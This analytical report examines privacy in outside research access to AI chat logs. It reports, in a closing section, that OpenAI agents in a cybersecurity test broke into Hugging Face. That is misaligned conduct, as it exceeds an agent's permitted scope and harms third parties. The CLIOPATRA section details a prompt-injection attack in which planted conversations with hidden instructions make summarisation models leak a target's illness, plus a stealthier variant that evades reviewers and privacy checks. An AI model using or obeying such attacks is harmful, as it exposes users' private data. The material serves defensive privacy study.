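Anthropic also had considerable influence before anyone wrote a draft. It chose three groups it already knew and trusted, partly because they could cope with the problems of a pilot, and it might not have invited a group with a more hostile question. It paid for the runs, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say over what data to share, which was probably better than leaving that decision to the legal department.

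Shao and colleagues describe their paper as both an independent study and "an academic collaboration with Anthropic". Both descriptions are fair. A Stanford grant supported the work, and the authors take sole responsibility for the conclusions. They also thank three people for feedback, two of whom helped write Anthropic's original Clio paper.

### The threat model

Anthropic wrote a threat model for the data it releases. It lists four harms:

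- Identity linkage: showing that a particular person used Claude, or what they discussed with it, such as their bankruptcy.
- Attribute disclosure: learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness, even if the data never state it.
- Small-group disclosure: learning something sensitive about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation.
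- Organisational disclosure: linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public, such as plans for a product.

An attacker can succeed without identifying one exact person. Narrowing a group to twenty real people is harmful if they all asked how to end a relationship, though it may be harmless if they all like swimming.

Anthropic models the attacker on the "motivated intruder" standard from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. This intruder is a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any publicly available resource. Anthropic also assumes the intruder has the best AI models, all the published data, and full knowledge of the method and questions. The intruder can search the web, social media, public records and datasets such as WildChat.

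Anthropic assumes an attacker who has only what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. Someone who knows the target personally may know more. An ex-partner, for example, may remember exactly what the target asked Claude in May. This extra knowledge is a less serious problem for groups than for individual records, because an ex-partner who recognises the topic of a large group still can't tell whether the target is in it.

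The threat model does not count broad patterns among users as a harm, since finding them is the purpose of the research. It therefore does not rule out the kind of leak that worried scientists in autumn 2026, in which research directions are revealed. Anthropic says researchers should address concerns about groups when they design a study.

The threat model also leaves out Anthropic's own handling of user data and its server security. It discounts planted conversations, the attack method in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), mainly because an attacker would not know when Anthropic was collecting its sample.

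### The missing one per cent

Anthropic does not treat the recovery of a hidden count as a harm in itself. Its example is a group of 100 conversations in which Claude rated each user's frustration as low, medium or high. The tool publishes 70% for low and 29% for medium, and hides the figure for high because it falls below the minimum. But every conversation has exactly one rating, so anyone can work out the hidden number:

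100 − 70 − 29 = 1

So one user was highly frustrated. This is harmless if the group is "people debugging websites", because nobody can tell which user it was, but it could be harmful if the group were small and recognisable and the question concerned something like suicidal thoughts.

The problem shrinks as groups grow, if the tool rounds its percentages. In a group of 1,000, 70% could mean about 695 to 705 conversations, and 29% about 285 to 295, so the hidden count could be from 0 to 20. A more reliable fix is to hide a second category whenever only one is missing.

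Researchers received many tables of this kind. Stanford's data cover 17 questions and include a cross-tabulation for each of the 136 possible pairs. One question sorts conversations by country, and the results include 153 countries. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed the absence of geographic analysis as one of Clio's protections against misuse. Anthropic has since relaxed that limit. The tool hides any combination with too few users, but more tables give an attacker more chances to recover a hidden count by subtraction.

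Combining different studies should help an attacker much less. Two samples of 250,000 conversations, drawn separately from Claude's much larger traffic, will have few conversations in common, so subtracting one study's results from another's won't isolate anyone. Anthropic says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time.

### The Imperial College audit

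Anthropic gave its threat model and the data it planned to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks to identify users or cause any of the other harms on the list. Anthropic supplied $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more.

According to Anthropic, the auditors identified no users and found no violation of the threat model, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Many unconnected people had used the software, and the group's description contained wording distinctive enough to identify the project. A private tool could be exposed in the same way if enough people used it, though Anthropic considers this very unlikely because the studies excluded its business customers.

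The company plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and itself run the auditors' method on future releases. A higher minimum will also hide more uncommon uses that researchers might want to study.

The $1,000 budget was reasonable for data of this size. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per attempt on Hacker News users. At that rate, $1,000 pays for 250 to 1,000 attempts, and Stanford's data contain 891 groups. But two weeks is short for data that will stay public.

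Anthropic also decided what counted as a violation, and the auditors tested only the finished data, not the system that produced it. The published threat model is a later version than the one the auditors received, and its passage on identifying software refers to their findings. The revision doesn't seem to have changed the verdict, since naming a popular tool exposes no person, small group or organisation. But the audit would be more convincing if the auditors had helped define a violation and published their own report.

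### Labels that no one outside could check

The researchers' results depend on Claude's judgement. Before the full run, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels matched only 56% of the time. The team then reworded the questions until all the labels matched on the same conversations.

A perfect score on ten examples is weak evidence of accuracy. If Claude answered a question correctly 74% of the time, it would still get all ten right about once in twenty tries (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The uncertainty is even larger than this suggests, because the team had adjusted the question's wording to fit those ten examples.

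The next test used 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how widely the labels were spread:

H_norm = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

Here K is the number of possible labels and pₖ is the share of conversations that get label k. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The question about how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75, so Claude was not giving every conversation the same label. But the score does not measure whether the labels were right, since a program that chose labels at random would score close to 1.

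WildChat was also a poor dataset for testing questions, because its users lean towards casual and creative requests. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's own teams avoid such errors by refining their questions on real data over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

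Anthropic's guidance to the researchers explains that if a question assumes every conversation has a problem, Claude will find one. For example, if asked about each user's attitude to running, Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. Claude also tends to describe things in the worst light, so it may label ordinary help with a legal question "uncredentialed legal advice". This is partly by design, because the instructions for naming groups slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

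Tamkin and colleagues had people check the tool against real Claude conversations, and only about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned group. But the groups they tested were based on topics, and Anthropic warns against citing that figure for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, both of which Oxford's study covers.

Readers can at least check the arithmetic. Anthropic's post says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning those that affect other people or are hard to undo. In Stanford's paper, the figure is 56% of the conversations that had a task to assess. Only 66% of conversations had one, so the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.56 × 0.66). Answers to a separate question support this reading. In those, Claude rated 7.8% of all conversations as high-stakes, close to the 7.9% implied by the first question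 (12% of the 66% with a task). Because Claude answered both questions, the two results could share the same mistakes.

METR was able to check Claude's estimates of how long tasks take against known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had already applied a similar method to 5,305 raw Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. METR estimated that Claude made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, but warned that the true productivity gain was probably much lower. With colleagues' transcripts, a researcher can read a strange case and ask the person what happened. The pilot gave METR a far larger and more varied sample, but METR couldn't read the conversations in it.

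Anthropic's economists were studying similar data. The company found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. It put METR in touch with these economists and says both teams' work improved. Overlapping studies can expose errors, as when Giglietto compared two sets of Facebook figures. They do so less reliably if both teams use the same company's data and the same model to label it.

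### Whether the pilot can grow

Anthropic found the pilot slow and demanding to run, and has not decided whether it can expand the programme. Computing was probably a small part of the cost. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the tool could process 100,000 conversations for about $49. At that rate, running each of the 17 questions on 250,000 conversations would cost roughly $2,000. Most of the effort seems to have gone into helping with the questions and reviewing the results by hand, work that grows with every new study.

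More studies would also make the unchecked labels a bigger problem, because researchers who know the tool less well will write worse questions. Anthropic could reduce this problem without showing outsiders any conversations. For the 2024 paper, its staff read 200 real conversations to check Claude's summaries. They could do the same for each outside study and publish the error rate for every question. This would require some employees to read users' chats, which Anthropic Insights was built to avoid, but a few hundred conversations per study would be enough to show which questions Claude often gets wrong.

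## Whether aggregate summaries can leak a single conversation

Anthropic's pilot released descriptions of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves, but such descriptions can still reveal private information from one person's chat. *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2026 by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, demonstrates this with an attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio, the tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. They planted conversations among those the tool analysed and got it to reveal the illnesses of invented patients. Anthropic considers the attack impractical against its real system. The sampling arithmetic mostly supports that view, but only for studies that draw a small share of a large pool of conversations.

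### Forty-nine planted conversations

Suppose a 47-year-old man tells Claude that he has had lung cancer and is now short of breath. A colleague who knows his age and has noticed the breathlessness wants to know the cause. The tool discards any group of fewer than 50 conversations, so the colleague plants 49, each describing a breathless 47-year-old man. The colleague uses several fake accounts because the tool also sets a minimum number of accounts.

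If the tool groups the man's conversation with the 49 planted ones, the group reaches 50 and the tool publishes a description of it. Otherwise, the group stays at 49 and the tool publishes nothing about it. So if a description appears, the group includes a conversation that wasn't planted. The planted conversations name no illness, so any illness in the description must come from the added conversation.

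A minimum group size protects a person by hiding them among others, which fails here because the others are all fake. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, blogging as Ted in *Research highlight*, notes that specialists have known about this weakness for decades. The new part is using hidden instructions to make an AI model write the secret into the description.

Those instructions work only if the small model that summarises each conversation copies them unchanged, as they direct, and the larger model that describes the group then follows them by including any medical history it finds. The description must then pass Clio's privacy check.

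The attack also depends on the first summary of the man's own conversation, because no later step can reveal his illness if that summary omits it. Clio prompts the small model to leave out identifying information, but in the version that ran on Claude models, 49% of the summaries still included the disease, 53% the patient's gender and 22% the age.

### Results on 100 invented patients

Attacking real people's chats would have been unethical, so the team had a Claude model write 100 medical conversations about invented patients, each with one of 47 diseases. They placed each conversation among 1,000 real ones from WildChat and attacked it. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of the possible diseases. Given only this information and no output from Clio, a Claude model guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

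The team tried four families of models. In the first two columns of results below, the attacker always answers, guessing if the descriptions reveal nothing. The simpler attack searches the descriptions for matching words, and the stronger one has an AI model read them. In the last two columns, the attacker searches for matching words but answers only if a description names a disease.

| Models running Clio | Right, by text matching | Right, with an AI model's help | Targets for whom the confident attacker answered | Share of those answers that were right |
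|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

According to the paper's conclusion, the attack extracts information from up to 65% of chats with almost perfect precision. That figure applies only to the Qwen version. The equivalent for the Claude version, which is closest to Anthropic's system, is 17%, because the confident attacker abstained on 83 of the 100 targets.

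The Claude version's 34% also overstates how much Clio leaked, because the attacker read only 17 of the 34 correct diseases from descriptions. The other 17 were guesses, most of which the attacker could have made without Clio. But the 17 that came from Clio are worse for the patients than 17 lucky guesses, because the attacker knows which answers to trust.

The test conversations were easier to attack than many real ones because the team's instructions required each to mention the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history. Real users often leave some of these out. But an attacker may know more than one symptom. When the attacker knew five, the attack on the Qwen version succeeded almost every time, though plain guessing was right about half the time.

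The team also tried to steal access keys from 100 conversations about building an app, and got 56 of them from the Claude version. Nobody could guess a random 24-character key, so all 56 came from Clio. However, each of those conversations included a request for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made the first summary more likely to include it. Few real users would make that request.

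### What happens with more conversations

The tool is less likely to group the planted conversations with the target's when it has more conversations to sort. The team tested this with an attacker who knew five symptoms. On the Claude version, the confident attacker got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, and all the answers were right.

Two targets in 100 is a small number to generalise from, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Each sample in Anthropic's pilot contained 250,000 conversations. If the trend continued, the rate at that size would be about 1%.

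Anthropic's groups were probably harder to attack than the team's. The team added groups as the number of conversations rose, keeping the average at 50 conversations per group. Stanford's results had 891 groups for about 250,000 conversations, an average of 280 or more per group. In a larger group, 49 planted conversations have less influence on the description, and the model that writes it reads only a sample, which may not include the target's conversation. The team did not test groups this large.

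Still, 1% of targets would be a bad result for a system that claims to protect everyone in it.

### Why the privacy check missed the leaks

Clio's final check rates each description from 1 to 5 and should remove any that scores 1 or 2. The team left this check out of the main tests and ran it separately on 163 descriptions, from all four versions, that had revealed a patient's disease to the confident attacker. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score of 5. The reasons in its output were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the checker for every version made no difference.

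These ratings are more reasonable than they seem, because thousands of 47-year-old men have had lung cancer, and an ordinary reader couldn't identify one from a description that mentions him. The colleague can identify him, having written the other 49 conversations, but the checker has no information about who wrote them. A stricter checker could remove every description that combines an age with an illness, but that would remove much of what health researchers want to read.

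Anthropic's staff also read every description in the pilot before releasing it, and they would probably have noticed one that listed a stranger's age, symptoms and medical history. The team behind the original attack therefore built a stealthier one, in which the description looks like an ordinary request that mentions a disease. On the Claude version, the stealthier attack worked almost as often as the original, but only about 15% of its descriptions contained the patient's age, gender or symptoms, compared with all of them before. A human reviewer would have little reason to stop the others.

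### Whether the attack would work on Anthropic's servers

In its August 2026 threat model, Anthropic calls planting conversations "extremely difficult in practice". It publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an attacker doesn't know when to plant conversations or what the researchers are asking. Planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a group above the minimum size, and get past automated and human review. Anthropic accepts that this is possible but considers the effort far out of proportion to the reward.

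Not knowing what question researchers will ask is a substantial obstacle for an attacker. The team wrote its hidden instructions for a version of Clio that asks what the user wants from the assistant. Oxford's researchers asked about users' feelings, and instructions written for one question may fail on another. Multiple-choice questions would make the attack even harder, because their results contain no free text where a secret could appear.

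*CLIOPATRA* answers that the design isn't secret from everyone. Outside researchers write the questions, and they or people they know could use that knowledge. Anthropic's threat model covers two separate attackers: one who plants conversations without knowing the study's design, and a malicious researcher who helps design the study but never sees a conversation. It leaves out a researcher who plants conversations or tells a friend what to plant. Someone who knew about METR's study could have guessed roughly when to plant them, because its sample had to include sessions from before and after a model release.

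Anthropic could close most of this gap with little effort by sampling only conversations that took place before the researchers proposed their study. An attacker would then have to plant conversations continually for studies that nobody had designed yet.

Soon after the first version of the paper came out in March 2026, Desfontaines said that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic wasn't publishing the data and analysed only a sample. But Desfontaines added that Anthropic hadn't relied on either fact in its original privacy analysis and had presented the design as safe in itself. Anthropic has since published the pilot's results, so only the second reason, sampling, still applies.

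### How much protection sampling gives

Anthropic describes the traffic it sampled from only as very large. Assume, purely for illustration, that each study drew its 250,000 conversations from a pool of 100 million. The chance that any one conversation enters the sample is then

250,000 / 100,000,000 = 1/400

For an average of 49 planted conversations to survive, the attacker has to plant

49 × 400 = 19,600

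Even then, the number of survivors will vary and fall below 49 about half the time. Planting 26,000 would raise the chance of enough surviving to about 98%. But the planted group would then usually pass the minimum without the target, so its appearance would no longer show that the target had joined. The attacker would have to rely on the description mentioning a disease. The model writes the description from only 50 of the group's conversations, so it would miss the target's about a quarter of the time.

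More planting doesn't help with the main problem, which is that the target's own conversation also has only a 1 in 400 chance of entering the sample. If the attack then works on 2% of the targets in the sample, as in the largest test, the overall chance of success is

1/400 × 2% = 1 in 20,000

Few people would plant 20,000 conversations for odds like that, so Anthropic is probably right about the pilot. Its plan to raise the minimum group size should help too. With a minimum of 500, the attacker would need to plant about 200,000 conversations, and the description would draw on the target's conversation only about one time in ten.

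Having to plant 20,000 conversations is not much of an obstacle by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which the team cites in its reply, describes a campaign to copy Claude's abilities that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The planted conversations would be less than 1% of that daily volume. This shows only that well-funded attackers can send text on this scale. Anthropic does not say whether any of those exchanges could have entered the kind of consumer sample used in the pilot, and it banned accounts when it found them.

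The risk to users is much higher if the pool is small. Suppose a researcher wants to study Hausa conversations and there are only 500,000. A sample of 250,000 would include half of them, so the attacker would need to plant only 98 conversations, and the target's conversation would have an even chance of being sampled. The same applies to any study of a rare illness, a small country or an unusual kind of misuse. Anthropic could keep the sampling rate low in these studies too, but then the researchers might have too few conversations to learn much.

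A person who often returns to the same subject is also easier to detect. Someone with 100 conversations about an illness in the pool of 100 million conversations has a 22% chance that at least one of them enters the sample.

### Other companies' systems

*CLIOPATRA* argues that systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are vulnerable to similar attacks, because none of the companies' privacy analyses mentions planted conversations. The paper does not test this on any of the three, and its argument is stronger for some than for others.

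The Microsoft system for studying health conversations with Copilot is the most like Clio. It removes personal details, has a language model summarise and group the conversations, and then names the groups. A planted instruction could therefore pass through it in the same way as through Clio.

OpenAI's system sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Because the categories are fixed, an attacker can't make the system write out someone's illness, and the team considers that kind of leak unlikely. But an attacker could place 99 fake users in a rare category, so that its figures appear only if a real user joins. The attacker could then subtract the fake users' answers to learn the real user's. This would reveal a label, such as a topic, but not the words of the conversation.

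The team couldn't tell whether ATLAS, the system Google used to study 15 million conversations, writes free-form descriptions or uses fixed labels, so the team's claim that ATLAS is vulnerable is the hardest of the three to assess.

### How URANIA adds noise

Google researchers had already built an alternative to Clio that uses differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change what is published. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, keep Clio's basic idea of grouping similar conversations but add random noise at three points:

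1. The software adds noise when it chooses the central point of each group, so that no single conversation can pull a group towards itself.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group before it drops the small ones. An attacker who plants 49 conversations can no longer tell whether a fiftieth has joined.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.

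Another language model then writes the description from those keywords, without access to the conversations. A planted instruction can still influence which keywords the first model picks, but it can't insert a sentence into the description.

One conversation can change five keyword counts by one each, so the noise in each count has a typical size of about 5/ε, where ε is the part of the total epsilon allotted to this step. At ε = 1, the noise is about 5, which is enough to hide one mention of lung cancer but not 200.

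Unlike a minimum group size, differential privacy protects a conversation even if an attacker wrote all the others. Its definition compares the results with and without one record, for every possible set of other records.

### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues tested URANIA on public conversations from LMSYS and compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio that adds no noise. The total epsilon below is the sum of the epsilons for the cluster centers, the cluster sizes, the keyword counts and the choice of keyword list.

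| Total epsilon | Share of topics that URANIA also found |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 17 | 72% |
| No noise | 91% |

At the strictest of these settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

The descriptions also became vaguer. In one test conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed it under Russian language support, while URANIA filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". AI judges still preferred URANIA's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored the descriptions separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

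### How far the attack's precision fell

*CLIOPATRA* tests its attack on URANIA with epsilons of 25 and 50. Against the Claude version of Clio, all of the confident attacker's answers were right. Against URANIA with the same models, 65% were right at an epsilon of 50 and 48% at 25. Noise sometimes caused a group's description to name a disease that none of its conversations had mentioned, so the attacker could no longer trust the descriptions. With the other three model families, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were right at an epsilon of 25. At 50, the attacker's answers were still all right against the Qwen version.

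A precision of 48% may be no better than guessing, since an attacker who knows five symptoms can name the disease about half the time without seeing any output. The team had also made URANIA easier to attack by giving it a keyword list that contained every possible disease, age and gender, and by letting it publish groups of any size. An ordinary list of 200 keywords might not include the target's disease.

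The formal guarantee at these settings is almost worthless, however:

e²⁵ ≈ 72,000,000,000

At an epsilon of 25, the guarantee allows a result to be up to 72 billion times as likely with the target's conversation in the data as without it. An attacker who initially saw a one-in-a-million chance that the conversation was in the data could end up more than 99.99% sure without breaking the guarantee. The improvement at this epsilon therefore comes from how the noise happened to affect this attack, and a cleverer attack might do better.

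Liu and colleagues' own leak test shows how much such results depend on the attack. They looked for traces of one sensitive conversation among 100, without planting anything. They scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Anyone relying on that test would have concluded that the simplified Clio hardly leaked.

Random sampling strengthens differential privacy, but it can't rescue a very weak setting. If an attacker doesn't know whether the target's conversation is in the sample, and each conversation has a chance q of being in it, the effective epsilon is

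ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

At the assumed rate of 1 in 400, an epsilon of 1 falls to about 0.004, which is excellent protection, but an epsilon of 25 falls only to 19.

One of the paper's three authors, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped build URANIA, so he has an interest in showing that Clio's approach is weaker. The team has published its code, so others can check the results.

### A much smaller epsilon in practice

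Google has since used URANIA on real users' data with a far stricter privacy setting. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images, and reports a total epsilon of at most 0.04 for all the published statistics. At that level, an attacker who is 50% sure that a conversation is in the data can become at most 51% sure.

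They could add so much more noise partly because they asked for less detail. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups of roughly 2,600 each. Liu and colleagues had aimed for about 150 conversations per group in the version without noise. Noise that would overwhelm a group of 150 has little effect on one of 2,600. The conversations were also a random sample, which may partly explain the low figure.

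Tucker-Ray and colleagues write that the differential privacy guarantee makes it impossible for planted instructions to expose sensitive data. This is a slight overstatement, since the guarantee only makes a leak unlikely, but at 0.04 the difference hardly matters. Their results suggest that a company can describe broad uses of its product with a meaningful guarantee, but they do not show that it could do the same for rare uses.

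Newer methods may recover some of the lost detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that group descriptions are too coarse for questions such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Its system starts from the researcher's questions, sorts each conversation into categories that answer them, and publishes an artificial table with similar patterns to the real one. On WildChat, it answered factual questions correctly 12.7 percentage points more often, on average, than the best earlier private method. But researchers have to know their questions in advance, so the system would be less useful for finding problems nobody had thought to look for.

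### Protecting a conversation or a person

URANIA's guarantee covers one conversation, but most people who use a chatbot regularly have many. Suppose a woman with diabetes has 30 conversations about insulin, and they all land in a small group where nobody else mentions it. Noise of about 5 would hide any one of those conversations, but not a count of 30. The word "insulin" would probably appear in the description, and someone who knew she was in the group could learn about her illness.

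Epsilon adds up over a person's conversations. At Google's epsilon of 0.04 per conversation, someone with ten conversations in the data has a total of 0.4, and an attacker who starts with 50% confidence can reach at most 60%. At 25 per conversation, the total is 250, which provides no meaningful guarantee.

A company can protect people instead of conversations by using at most one conversation from each user, but it would then lose most of the data from its heaviest users and couldn't study how a person's use changes over time. Or it could allow several conversations per user and add more noise to compensate. Liu and colleagues left protection for whole users to future work. Clio does better in one respect, because it requires a minimum number of accounts per group, which stops a single heavy user from forming a group alone. An attacker with enough fake accounts can still get around this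 requirement.

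## Visiting researchers and auditors at OpenAI

Outsiders with closer access to the records can catch more errors, but they can also leak more. In Anthropic's pilot, company staff ran every query and the outsiders saw only the results. OpenAI used a similarly closed design for its first large study of ChatGPT, published in 2025. In June 2026 it offered selected economists usage data to analyse themselves. In late July and August it let three outside investigators read raw records of what its AI agents had done and written.

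### How People Use ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) is a working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and academic co-authors, including David Deming of Harvard. OpenAI says it analyzes 1.5 million conversations, while the HBS AI Institute at Harvard gives a figure of about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025. The paper uses more than one sample, which probably explains the difference.

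Software first removed names and other identifiers from the messages. A language model then sorted each message into categories the team had fixed in advance. A nurse's request for help with a discharge letter, for example, would add one work message about writing to the published statistics. Nobody on the research team, including Deming and OpenAI's own staff, read any users' messages.

OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* advertises the company's Privacy Filter as going far beyond standard tools, but such filters still miss unusual identifiers. A missed name matters less in this design than when contractors read chats, because only a model processes the text, and it can output only a label from the list. However, nobody could check the labels against the chats. The team instead tested its classifiers on WildChat, as Anthropic's partners later did, but WildChat's users don't represent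 other users well.

The team also wanted to know how people in different jobs use ChatGPT. Joining chat logs to employment records is risky because occupation and employer are quasi-identifiers, and the joined record reveals more about a person than either source alone. The team therefore used a "data clean room" for both employment and education data, according to the paper's introduction, reproduced in *人们如何使用ChatGPT*. According to United Nations University, this secure environment allowed only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. The researchers never had direct access to any individual user's job or education.

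A minimum group size of 100 doesn't prevent differencing, so whoever approves the queries has to notice when two of them cover almost the same group. This is feasible for one paper with a few dozen queries but much harder for an ongoing programme.

The study also left out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who was logged out. That kept much confidential work out of the data, so the paper's figures for work use exclude employees whose companies pay for ChatGPT.

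### The Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI announced the Economic Research Exchange on 8 June 2026. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. Researchers also get "approved, privacy-safe product and usage data" under a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI states in the call that it "will not under any circumstances be sharing conversation data". This still allows anything from national totals to a table with one row per user, and OpenAI hasn't published which of these it considers privacy-safe. It seems to decide project by project, since the application form asks how detailed the data should be, what each row should represent, and whether the researcher needs to link it to outside data.

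A table that contains no conversation text can still expose people. For example, it might have one row per user, with their occupation, city, first week of use and share of messages about health. If 40 dentists in one city use ChatGPT and they started at random times over three years, each would share a starting week with an average of only 0.25 other dentists. Someone who remembers when a dentist colleague signed up would have about a 78% chance of finding only one matching row, which would show the share of that colleague's messages that are about health. OpenAI's ban on sharing conversations would not rule out such a table, though OpenAI might well refuse to supply it.

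Links to other data make this more likely. OpenAI gives priority to applicants with "access to unique data", which for a labour economist might mean payroll or tax records. Such records make the research valuable, because researchers can't tell from ChatGPT's logs alone whether a user gets a raise, but they are also the second source that an attacker would need. A clean room like the one in the 2025 study could handle such links, but OpenAI has not said whether Exchange projects will use it or be subject to the minimum of 100 users.

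OpenAI also hasn't said where the researchers work. The call requires "the visiting researcher or their RA" to do the hands-on analysis, and the application form asks for the name of the person who would "join" the project and may have to pass a technical screening. This wording suggests that the person works inside OpenAI's systems, but it's unclear whether they can download anything. UK Biobank found that an enclave protects very little if researchers can export their own files unchecked.

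OpenAI reviews the work before publication. Researchers "retain independence in study design and analysis", but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate anything they make public with the company. The stated aims are accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is vaguer than any of the four grounds in Anthropic's agreements, since a company can always argue that an unwelcome number lacks context. But the terms in the call are preliminary, and the signed contracts may be narrower.

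OpenAI also shapes the research by choosing the projects. Its ten suggested topics are all economic. Some, such as whether AI concentrates market power or displaces workers, could produce uncomfortable answers, but none concerns how often ChatGPT gives bad advice. Applicants may propose other topics, though OpenAI scores proposals partly on relevance to its priorities.

OpenAI (2026) updated its launch post on 5 August to say that it had chosen the first cohort. Its list of collaborators names 19 researchers on 14 projects, including people at universities in Belgium, France and Japan. The US census centres would generally admit a narrower group because of their residency rule.

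It is unclear whether any of the projects has started. Researchers must finish their contracts and data approvals before they begin, and the list showed no results in November 2026. The lack of results isn't a sign of trouble, because even the shortest projects last two to six months. A team that began on the day of the announcement could still be working in February 2027.

The same list includes three professors who work part-time on OpenAI's team as economists in residence and three PhD students who are visiting researchers. They are harder to classify as outsiders, and OpenAI doesn't specify what data they can see.

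### Insider risk with and without company-run queries

A dishonest member of Anthropic's pilot could have leaked very little, because Anthropic later published the results it had given the groups. The member's best chance of exposing someone would have been to plant conversations or to tell a friend what to plant. If the Exchange's data has one row per user, a dishonest member there could filter it for the person they want to expose, without any planted conversations.

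The number of people matters too. If each of the 14 projects adds one assistant to the 19 named researchers, 33 people will handle data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 1 in 200 chance of misusing or losing it. The chance that at least one does so is then

1 − 0.995³³ ≈ 15%

The non-disclosure agreement should make a leak less likely, since an economist who broke it could lose access and reputation, and perhaps be sued. But the agreement is between the researcher and OpenAI, so users are not parties to it. It also carries no threat comparable to the prison term that a US census researcher faces or the contempt powers of the judge in the New York Times case.

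The agreement could also prevent a researcher from disclosing flaws in the data. Fabio Giglietto was free to announce that Facebook's figures were inconsistent, but an Exchange researcher who found half the users missing from the data might need OpenAI's approval before announcing it.

In return, researchers who handle the data can right away follow up an odd result, try a different definition, or discover that a column doesn't mean what its label suggests. Anthropic's partners couldn't do any of this. The Exchange also saves OpenAI work because, under the call, researchers may not rely on OpenAI's economists for custom analysis. This is probably why OpenAI could take on 14 projects when Anthropic found three demanding.

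Neither programme lets outsiders compare a label with the conversation it describes. The Exchange therefore accepts more insider risk than Anthropic did without fixing the main weakness of Anthropic's pilot. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for economists, because many of their questions depend on who uses ChatGPT and how much, but it would be a bad one for someone studying how the model behaves.

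### METR's six days on OpenAI's premises

METR received only grouped results in Anthropic's pilot, but it had much closer access to the records at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

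The records came from internal tests, so they are not deployment transcripts and contain no customers' chats. OpenAI's main concern was its own secrets, but logs of a break-in can contain the victim's private data, so Hugging Face also had an interest in who read them. The terms would also suit an audit of agents working for customers.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, read about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript covered one agent's run and included its actions and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had written. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redactions.

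The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers too. After the first visit, OpenAI sent their half-written draft to their outside accounts, which suggests that they had been writing on OpenAI's systems and that the raw transcripts stayed there. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

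METR accepted no fee, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were adequate. The Decoder reports that METR had just called for independent investigators to study how such motives arise from training, so the terms excluded one of the questions METR cared about most.

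### What OpenAI could remove from the report

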